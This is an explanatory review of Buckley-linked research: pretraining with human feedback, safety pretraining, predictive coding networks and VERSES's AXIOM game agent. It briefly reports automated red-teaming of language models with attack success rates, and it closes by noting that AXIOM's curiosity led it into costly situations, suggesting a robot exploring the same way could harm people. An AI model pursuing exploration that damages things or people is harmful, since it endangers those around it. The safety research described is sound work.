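RLHF corrects a model after it has learned to imitate bad text. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, asked whether developers could teach the preferences during pretraining instead. Buckley was one of eight authors. They compared standard pretraining with five alternatives, all of which scored the training text automatically:

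- Filtering drops documents with low average scores.
- Conditional training labels each sentence or line of code as good or bad, trains on all of it, and asks for good text when someone uses the model.
- Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of words in low-scoring passages.
- Reward-weighted regression gives each passage a weight of exp(reward/β), the same factor as in the 2022 formula.
- Advantage-weighted regression does the same after subtracting the reward that the model expected.

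Conditional training is closest in spirit to the Bayesian idea. The model learns what text looks like given that it is good, and still learns about the world from the rest of the text.

The models were small even for 2023, with 124 million parameters each, and were trained on 3.32 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers tried to reduce toxic language, personal data such as email addresses, and Python code that broke the language's standard style guide. The average toxicity score was about a thirteenth as high after conditional training (0.0011) as after standard pretraining (0.0141).

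Only conditional training offered one of the best compromises between good behaviour and general ability on all three tasks. Filtering did slightly better on Python style, but it reduced ability more there and on personal data. Both weighted methods brought little improvement. In programming, however, models trained conditionally solved fewer test problems than standard ones.

The researchers then had another language model write prompts designed to provoke bad output and improve them over ten rounds. Conditional training resisted the attacks far better than standard pretraining on toxicity and personal data, but the attacks were still getting more effective when the test ended. The labels also create a risk, because they let the model produce bad text on request.

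To compare early with late correction, Korbak and colleagues took standard models that had seen 50% or 90% of the training text and used feedback only for the remainder. For personal data, the scores were:

| When the model received feedback | Detected items per character |
|---|---|
| Throughout pretraining | 0.0013 |
| Last 1.66 billion tokens | 0.0018 |
| Last 300 million tokens | 0.0023 |

The authors describe early training as two to three times as effective as the shortest fine-tuning, though these figures give a ratio of about 1.8. They suggest that learning good behaviour from the start works better than learning bad behaviour and then unlearning it. The experiment cannot quite establish that, because the models that received feedback earlier also received more of it. It also does not show that pretraining beats RLHF. The authors tried fine-tuning with reinforcement learning and a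 KL penalty, the method analysed in the 2022 paper, but left it out because its results were not competitive.

A further limit was that the same automatic detectors supplied the rewards and graded the finished models. A model could therefore score well by avoiding text that a detector classed as toxic, whether or not a person would have agreed.

### Larger tests of safety in pretraining

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, applied the idea to a model with 1.7 billion parameters, about fourteen times as large. They measured how often harmful requests succeeded after safety training followed by further training on school mathematics. Ordinary safety training had brought the rate close to zero for every model, but the harmless mathematics training undid much of that reduction in models with standard pretraining.

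They changed the pretraining text one step at a time. With unfiltered web text, 38.8% of the attacks succeeded. Keeping only the safest text raised the rate to 43.8%, perhaps because the model had never seen harmful material and so hadn't learned how to respond to it. The rate fell to 33.6% after they added harmful text rewritten with explanations and context, to 25.1% after they added examples of refusals, and to 20.0% after they added moral lessons.

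Maini and colleagues then put a warning tag in harmful passages, an idea close to conditional training, and steered the model away from continuations that made the tag likely. The success rate fell to about 8%, compared with about 30% when they added tags only during fine-tuning. That comparison probably overstates the benefit of early tagging, since the 8% model seems to have been trained on the rewritten text as well. The fall from 20% to 8% is a fairer measure of what the tags and steering added.

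This is good support for the 2023 paper's main claim, on a larger model and with a tougher test. It gives less support to filtering, which had been a strong competitor in 2023. Developers have not necessarily followed the paper's advice. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a model whose makers filtered harmful material out of the pretraining text and trained for safety afterwards. They trained a separate copy of the model on safety and used it as one of two teachers for the final version. This is only one model, but its training is closer to the practice that Korbak and colleagues criticised than to the one they proposed.

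### Buckley's contribution and views on AI risk

Buckley was an adviser on both papers, judging by the account of contributions in Korbak's thesis. For the 2022 paper, Korbak had the initial idea, sketched the central proof and wrote the draft, while Perez and Buckley advised on how to frame it and commented on the text. Perez had the idea for the 2023 paper, Korbak turned it into experiments and did most of the work, and Buckley was one of four people who gave feedback throughout. The link to active inference in the 2022 paper fits Buckley's interests closely, but Korbak does not say in the thesis who suggested it.

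In a short ethics statement in the 2022 paper, Buckley, Korbak and Perez give two reasons for studying RLHF. Language models can amplify the sexist, racist and homophobic views in their training text, and they can serve as a testbed for aligning "future, more powerful machine learning systems". The three warn that people could use RLHF to spread misinformation or generate harmful content, but they expect little risk from the paper itself because the work is theoretical.

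This commits Buckley, as a co-author, to the view that aligning more powerful systems is a problem worth working on now. It gives no estimate of how great the danger is or how soon it might come. Writing alone in the thesis, Korbak went further and called alignment "the defining challenge of this decade".

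## Predictive coding networks and the game-playing system AXIOM

In his papers with Korbak, Buckley used existing deep learning methods and tried to correct what they produced. His other machine learning work looks for different ways to learn. It takes its aims from the brain, seeking systems that learn locally, need little data and represent how uncertain they are. Predictive coding networks are mainly an attempt at local learning. AXIOM, which Buckley and colleagues built at VERSES, is mainly an attempt to learn quickly while keeping track of uncertainty.

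### How a predictive coding network learns

Backpropagation runs a network forwards to get an answer, then passes the error back through every layer to work out how each weight (the strength of a connection) should change. It is very effective but not local, because each change depends on signals from distant parts of the network.

In a predictive coding network, each neuron has its own prediction error. Take a chain of three neurons, with a weight of 2 on the first connection and 1 on the second. Training on one example goes like this:

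1. The trainer sets the first neuron to 1. The middle neuron becomes 2, and so does the last one, which gives the network's answer.
2. The correct answer is 4, so the trainer fixes the last neuron at 4. This creates an error of 2 there.
3. The middle neuron moves to the value that makes the sum of the squared errors smallest. It settles at 3, which is 1 above what the first neuron predicts. The last neuron is now also 1 above its prediction.
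4. Each weight changes in proportion to the activity at the start of its connection times the error at the end. The changes are 1 × 1 = 1 for the first weight and 3 × 1 = 3 for the second.

With every variance set to 1, the free energy from the 2017 review is half the sum of the squared errors, so settling is a form of variational inference. Each weight's update then depends only on the two neurons it connects.

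*Predictive Coding Approximates Backprop along Arbitrary Computation Graphs* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020; published in *Neural Computation* in 2022) showed how predictive coding can match backpropagation. James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz had already shown this for simple layered networks. The paper extended the result to computation graphs, which break a calculation into simple operations and can represent almost any program. The proof works backwards from the output. Once the network has settled, the error at each point is the sum of the errors at the points it feeds into, with each error multiplied by how strongly the earlier point affects the later one. Backpropagation computes its corrections by the same rule.

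To match backpropagation, every operation must be smooth enough to have a slope, and the errors must have time to settle. The network must also hold its predictions at their original values during settling, which researchers call the fixed prediction assumption. Under these conditions, the error at the last neuron in the chain stays at 2 and the middle error settles at 2. The weight changes calculated from these errors and the original activities are 2 and 4, as in backpropagation.

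Millidge and colleagues trained an image network on photographs of house numbers and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small colour pictures. They also trained recurrent networks, which process sequences, to classify names and to predict the next character in Shakespeare. Predictive coding and backpropagation performed almost identically, as expected of two methods that compute the same corrections. The experiments therefore show that predictive coding works but give no reason to prefer it to backpropagation.

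The networks also needed far more computation. They took 100 to 200 settling steps, each requiring about as much computation as one backward pass, and the image network used roughly a hundred times as much as the network it was compared with. The authors responded that neurons in a brain, or in a chip designed like one, would all settle at the same time. This is a reasonable argument about hardware, but they ran their tests on ordinary computers.

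The case for biological plausibility also has gaps. To satisfy the fixed prediction assumption, a neuron would have to remember its original value while its activity changed. Errors also travel back through the same weights that carried the predictions forward. Since a typical synapse works in one direction, the brain would need a second set of connections with matching strengths. The researchers also gave every error the same precision, which removes the weighting by reliability that made the original theory a theory of uncertainty. They suggested that a network could learn the precisions as well.

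### Does settling first make learning easier?

An engineer has little reason to pay a hundred times as much for the same result. But without the fixed prediction assumption the results differ, and the difference might be useful. Innocenti, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Only Strict Saddles in the Energy Landscape of Predictive Coding Networks?*, worked out what a network without it is actually minimising. For the chain of three neurons, with input x, correct answer y and weights w₁ and w₂, the energy after settling is:

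E = (y − w₂w₁x)² / 2(1 + w₂²)

The numerator is the squared error that backpropagation would reduce. The denominator is new and comes from the uncertainty the model assigns to the middle neuron.

Its effect is clearest when all the weights are close to zero. Training is like walking downhill on a landscape where height is error. This region contains a saddle, a level place from which the ground falls away in some directions. In a network with two or more hidden layers (the layers between input and output), the ordinary saddle is extremely flat. If all the weights are zero, changing one of them doesn't change the output, because every path through the network still contains a zero weight. If the correct answer is 4, half the squared error is 8, and it stays at 8 when the last weight is raised to 0.1. The settled energy falls to about 7.9 because the last weight also appears on the bottom of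 the fraction, so gradient descent can move away from the saddle.

Innocenti and colleagues proved this for linear networks of any depth, at the zero point and at a family of similar saddles, and conjectured that it holds for every saddle. They then tested nonlinear networks, including one for CIFAR-10, by starting their weights near zero. Predictive coding escaped the saddle much faster than backpropagation at the same learning rate.

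The experiments confirm the theory, but they use an unusually poor starting point. Engineers normally begin with larger weights and use tools such as skip connections, which let signals bypass layers and already help with this saddle. The proof also requires the network to settle completely, which takes more steps in deeper networks, where the flat saddle is worst. The researchers acknowledged this, writing that earlier claims of universally faster learning "may have been overstated".

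Francesco Innocenti, then Buckley's doctoral student, conceived the study, proved two of the three theorems, ran all the experiments and wrote the paper, according to Innocenti's thesis, *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025). El Mehdi Achour proved the third theorem, and Buckley and Ryan Singh contributed to conceptual discussions.

### Training networks with 128 layers

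In 2020, Millidge and colleagues expected that scaling predictive coding up to more advanced networks would be "relatively straightforward", but it proved difficult. Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025), in *μPC*, identified two reasons why deep versions fail. Signals can shrink or grow at every layer until they vanish or explode, which also happens in backpropagation. Settling also gets harder, because the energy landscape comes to resemble a long, narrow valley, and gradient descent needs many steps to reach the bottom.

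To keep signals from vanishing or exploding, Buckley and his colleagues borrowed a method from backpropagation. Each hidden layer multiplies its output by 1/√(width × depth) and adds the result to the signal from the layer before. In a network 512 neurons wide and 128 layers deep, that factor is 1/256, which keeps the sum at a sensible size.

This was enough to train networks with up to 128 layers, which Innocenti and colleagues believed no local method had done before. Accuracy reached about 98% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, after five passes through the training data, and about 89% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, in fewer than 15. The researchers could also tune the learning rates on an 8-layer network and reuse them at 128 layers, which saves a lot of compute-heavy trial and error.

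Both datasets are easy, and much shallower networks do well on them, so the achievement is stable training at that depth, not accuracy. The narrow valley remained, and each network used as many settling steps as it had hidden layers. Performance fell when the researchers allowed only one step. A 128-layer network therefore still needs a lot of computation on ordinary hardware.

Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz continued the work without Buckley in *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks* (2026). They proved that in linear networks with suitable scaling, the corrections from predictive coding approach those from backpropagation as the network becomes much wider than it is deep. In experiments, they found evidence of the same convergence in image networks and transformers, the design behind language models. They suggest that a brain, which is much wider than it is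 deep, could get the effect of backpropagation using only local signals.

This is encouraging for the neuroscience, but it weakens the hope of beating backpropagation. The denominator in the energy formula makes the saddle easier to escape, and it approaches 1 in these very wide networks. The closer predictive coding comes to backpropagation, the less it can improve on it. Innocenti and colleagues still say it "remains to be seen" whether predictive coding can scale to datasets as large as ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs.

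### From Atari to Gameworld

VERSES used a different approach for its game-playing agents. In a 2024 research plan, the company argued that predictive coding was unsuitable for reinforcement learning tasks because its bell curves could not represent the range of possibilities that sophisticated planning requires. VERSES wanted richer distributions that could still be updated with little computation.

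The plan also responded to other scientists, who had said that mathematical arguments for active inference were not enough and had asked for results on standard benchmarks. VERSES accepted that this criticism was fair and chose Atari 100k, a test on 26 classic video games in which an agent gets 100,000 steps of play, or about two hours. The company hoped to publish results by the end of 2024 and then to show human-level play after 10,000 steps, or about 12 minutes.

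In January 2025 VERSES published *Achieving Human-Level Atari Gameplay with Object-Centric Priors and Active Inference*, apparently the Atari post that the company's site lists under Buckley's name. The post showed an agent predicting the movement of objects in Pong, Boxing and Freeway, but included scores only for Pong. The agent played Pong almost perfectly after 10,000 steps, and even its worst runs were competitive with IRIS, a deep learning system, at low amounts of data. Results varied a good deal with the random seed, the arbitrary number that starts each run, and VERSES described them as work in progress.

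VERSES does not appear to have published results for the full set of Atari games. Four months later it released Gameworld 10k, a set of ten simple games it had designed, and in June 2025 it listed the results among the demonstrations it had promised. Its press release called Gameworld an "Atari Challenge", although none of the ten is an Atari game.

VERSES's *AXIOM*, a post about the new system, gives two scientific reasons for the change. Researchers cannot easily alter Atari games to see how an agent adapts, and the games have quirks. In Pong, for instance, the ball periodically disappears, and in Kaboom the player loses a life long after missing the bombs. In Gameworld, objects have a single colour, move in straight segments and affect each other only at close range, and points arrive as soon as they are earned.

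These conditions are sensible for studying a particular kind of learning. They also match almost exactly the assumptions that VERSES built into its agent, and the company acknowledged that "AXIOM's success on Gameworld 10k stems precisely from this alignment".

### How AXIOM learns a game

Buckley is the last author of *AXIOM* (Heins, Van de Maele, Tschantz and colleagues, 2025), which describes a game-playing agent of the same name. The agent uses four mixture models and no neural network. A mixture model represents data as coming from a number of clusters, each with its own simple distribution.

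- The slot model divides the picture into objects. It treats each object as a blob with a position, colour and size, and assigns every pixel to the blob that explains it best.
- The identity model groups objects by colour and shape, so that what the agent learns about one red square applies to all of them.
- The transition model holds a shared library of simple motions, such as falling or sliding.
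- The recurrent model links events. It groups situations by the object's state, its nearest neighbour, the agent's action and the reward, and uses them to predict the next motion and the next reward.

In Bounce, a game modelled on Pong, the recurrent model can learn from a single example that a ball near the bat will switch from falling to rising.

All four models start small and grow. When a new observation arrives, AXIOM calculates how well each existing cluster explains it. If none explains it well enough, AXIOM creates a new cluster. Otherwise, it updates the one that fits best. Every 500 frames it also tries merging clusters in the recurrent model, and keeps a merger if it lowers the expected free energy. For example, after losing points for missing the ball in several places, it can combine those events into a rule that covers the whole bottom edge. It processes each frame once, by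 variational inference, and does not need to store old frames and retrain on them.

To choose an action, AXIOM simulates between 64 and 512 possible futures. It scores them by expected free energy, which here combines the expected reward with how much the recurrent model would learn from each plan.

### Scores, size and speed

Heins and colleagues compared AXIOM with two deep reinforcement learning systems known for learning from little data. BBF learns which actions lead to reward without building a model of the game, while DreamerV3, from Google DeepMind, learns a model and trains on play simulated with it. Each system played every game ten times, for 10,000 steps each time. The table shows the average total reward, including points lost while learning. The last column shows results for AXIOM without its reward for gaining information.

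| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 |

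AXIOM had the highest average of the three systems in six games and tied for the highest in two others. It clearly won Explode, Fruits, Gold and Hunt, but in Bounce and Impact its results varied enough between runs to overlap with DreamerV3's. The paper's text describes AXIOM as matching or beating both rivals in every game, but its average was lower than both of theirs in Cross and Drive.

The last column shows that AXIOM scored higher without curiosity in eight of the ten games, a surprising result for a system meant to demonstrate active inference, though some of the differences are small. Without curiosity, it would have beaten both rivals in every game except Bounce. The researchers explain that curiosity leads the agent into situations that are informative but lose it points. Curiosity might help over a longer run, but over 10,000 steps most of AXIOM's advantage seems to come from its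 built-in assumptions about objects. In another test that supports this reading, the average score rose in nine games when the researchers set the distance at which objects interact by hand instead of leaving AXIOM to learn it.

AXIOM's models had 0.3 to 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. AXIOM took 18 milliseconds to learn from a frame, while BBF took 135 and DreamerV3 took 221. But AXIOM also spent 252 to 534 milliseconds planning each step. BBF does not plan, so AXIOM took at least twice as long per step as BBF. AXIOM was still much faster than DreamerV3, which needed about a second per step.

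The researchers also changed the objects' shapes or colours halfway through a game. New shapes barely affected AXIOM in Explode. New colours caused a slight drop in performance, followed by a recovery, because AXIOM treated the recoloured objects as new types and had to learn how they moved.

The results are impressive for such small models, but the setting is narrow. The same group designed the agent and the games, while BBF and DreamerV3 used settings from other benchmarks. The paper lists the hand-made assumptions as its main limitation and leaves Atari and Minecraft to future work.

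### The company's claims and the outside review

VERSES made stronger claims in a white paper for non-specialists, *Mastering Gameworld 10k in Minutes with the AXIOM ‘Digital Brain’*. On a scale from 0 for random play to 1 for optimal play, it reported scores of 0.77 for AXIOM, 0.48 for DreamerV3 and 0.49 for BBF. It also claimed that AXIOM did better in all ten games, but the research paper's figures for Cross and Drive contradict that.

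The white paper also claimed that AXIOM needed 3,175 steps and 0.16 hours of computing to play competently, while DreamerV3 needed 24,207 steps and 6.23 hours. At the speeds in the research paper, 3,175 steps would take AXIOM at least 0.24 hours. That would still be a large advantage over DreamerV3, but smaller than the 39-fold advantage the company advertised.

According to VERSES, the data science firm Soothsayer Analytics audited the mathematics, code and results before publication and confirmed them. *Verses’ AXIOM* (Deshpande, Chauhan and Agrawal, 2025), the audit report, is labelled an "Independent Validation Report" on its title page, but Varun Agrawal was a research assistant at VERSES. Soothsayer also became the first reseller of VERSES's commercial product, Genius, according to an undated VERSES announcement. The audit may well have caught errors in the code, but these ties make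 it weak evidence of independent replication. It also could not answer the main objection, that the games suit the agent.

VERSES released the code for both AXIOM and Gameworld, so other researchers can repeat the comparison, but none appears to have published an independent test by December 2026. *Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models* (2025) cites AXIOM as an example of planning in "simplified Atari-style games" but reports no new test of it.

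### Is an active inference agent easier to trust?

VERSES presented explainability as a reason to trust its agents. In the white paper, the company promised "full interpretability", said this would suit regulators, and argued that people would give more autonomy to a system whose behaviour they could predict. Its research list also includes a paper that proposes a framework for designing explainable AI with active inference.

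AXIOM's variables stand for positions, colours and shapes, unlike those in most large neural networks, so the researchers could draw the path it predicted for each object. In the game Impact, they could also map where it predicted a loss of points. These places clustered at the bottom of the screen, where the player misses the ball. Both kinds of picture would be useful for debugging the agent.

However, the evidence consists mainly of such illustrations and does not include tests of how well people can use them to predict or correct the agent's behaviour. The displays are easy to read partly because the games contain only a few plain shapes. VERSES proposed handling more detailed scenes by building objects out of parts, such as the wheels and windows of a car, but showed only an example of how such a scene might be divided into parts.

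An agent can be unsafe even when its plans are easy to read. Gameworld did not test for harm, but in Gold, AXIOM's curiosity led it towards situations where it lost points. A robot that explored in the same way could damage things or hurt people while it learned.
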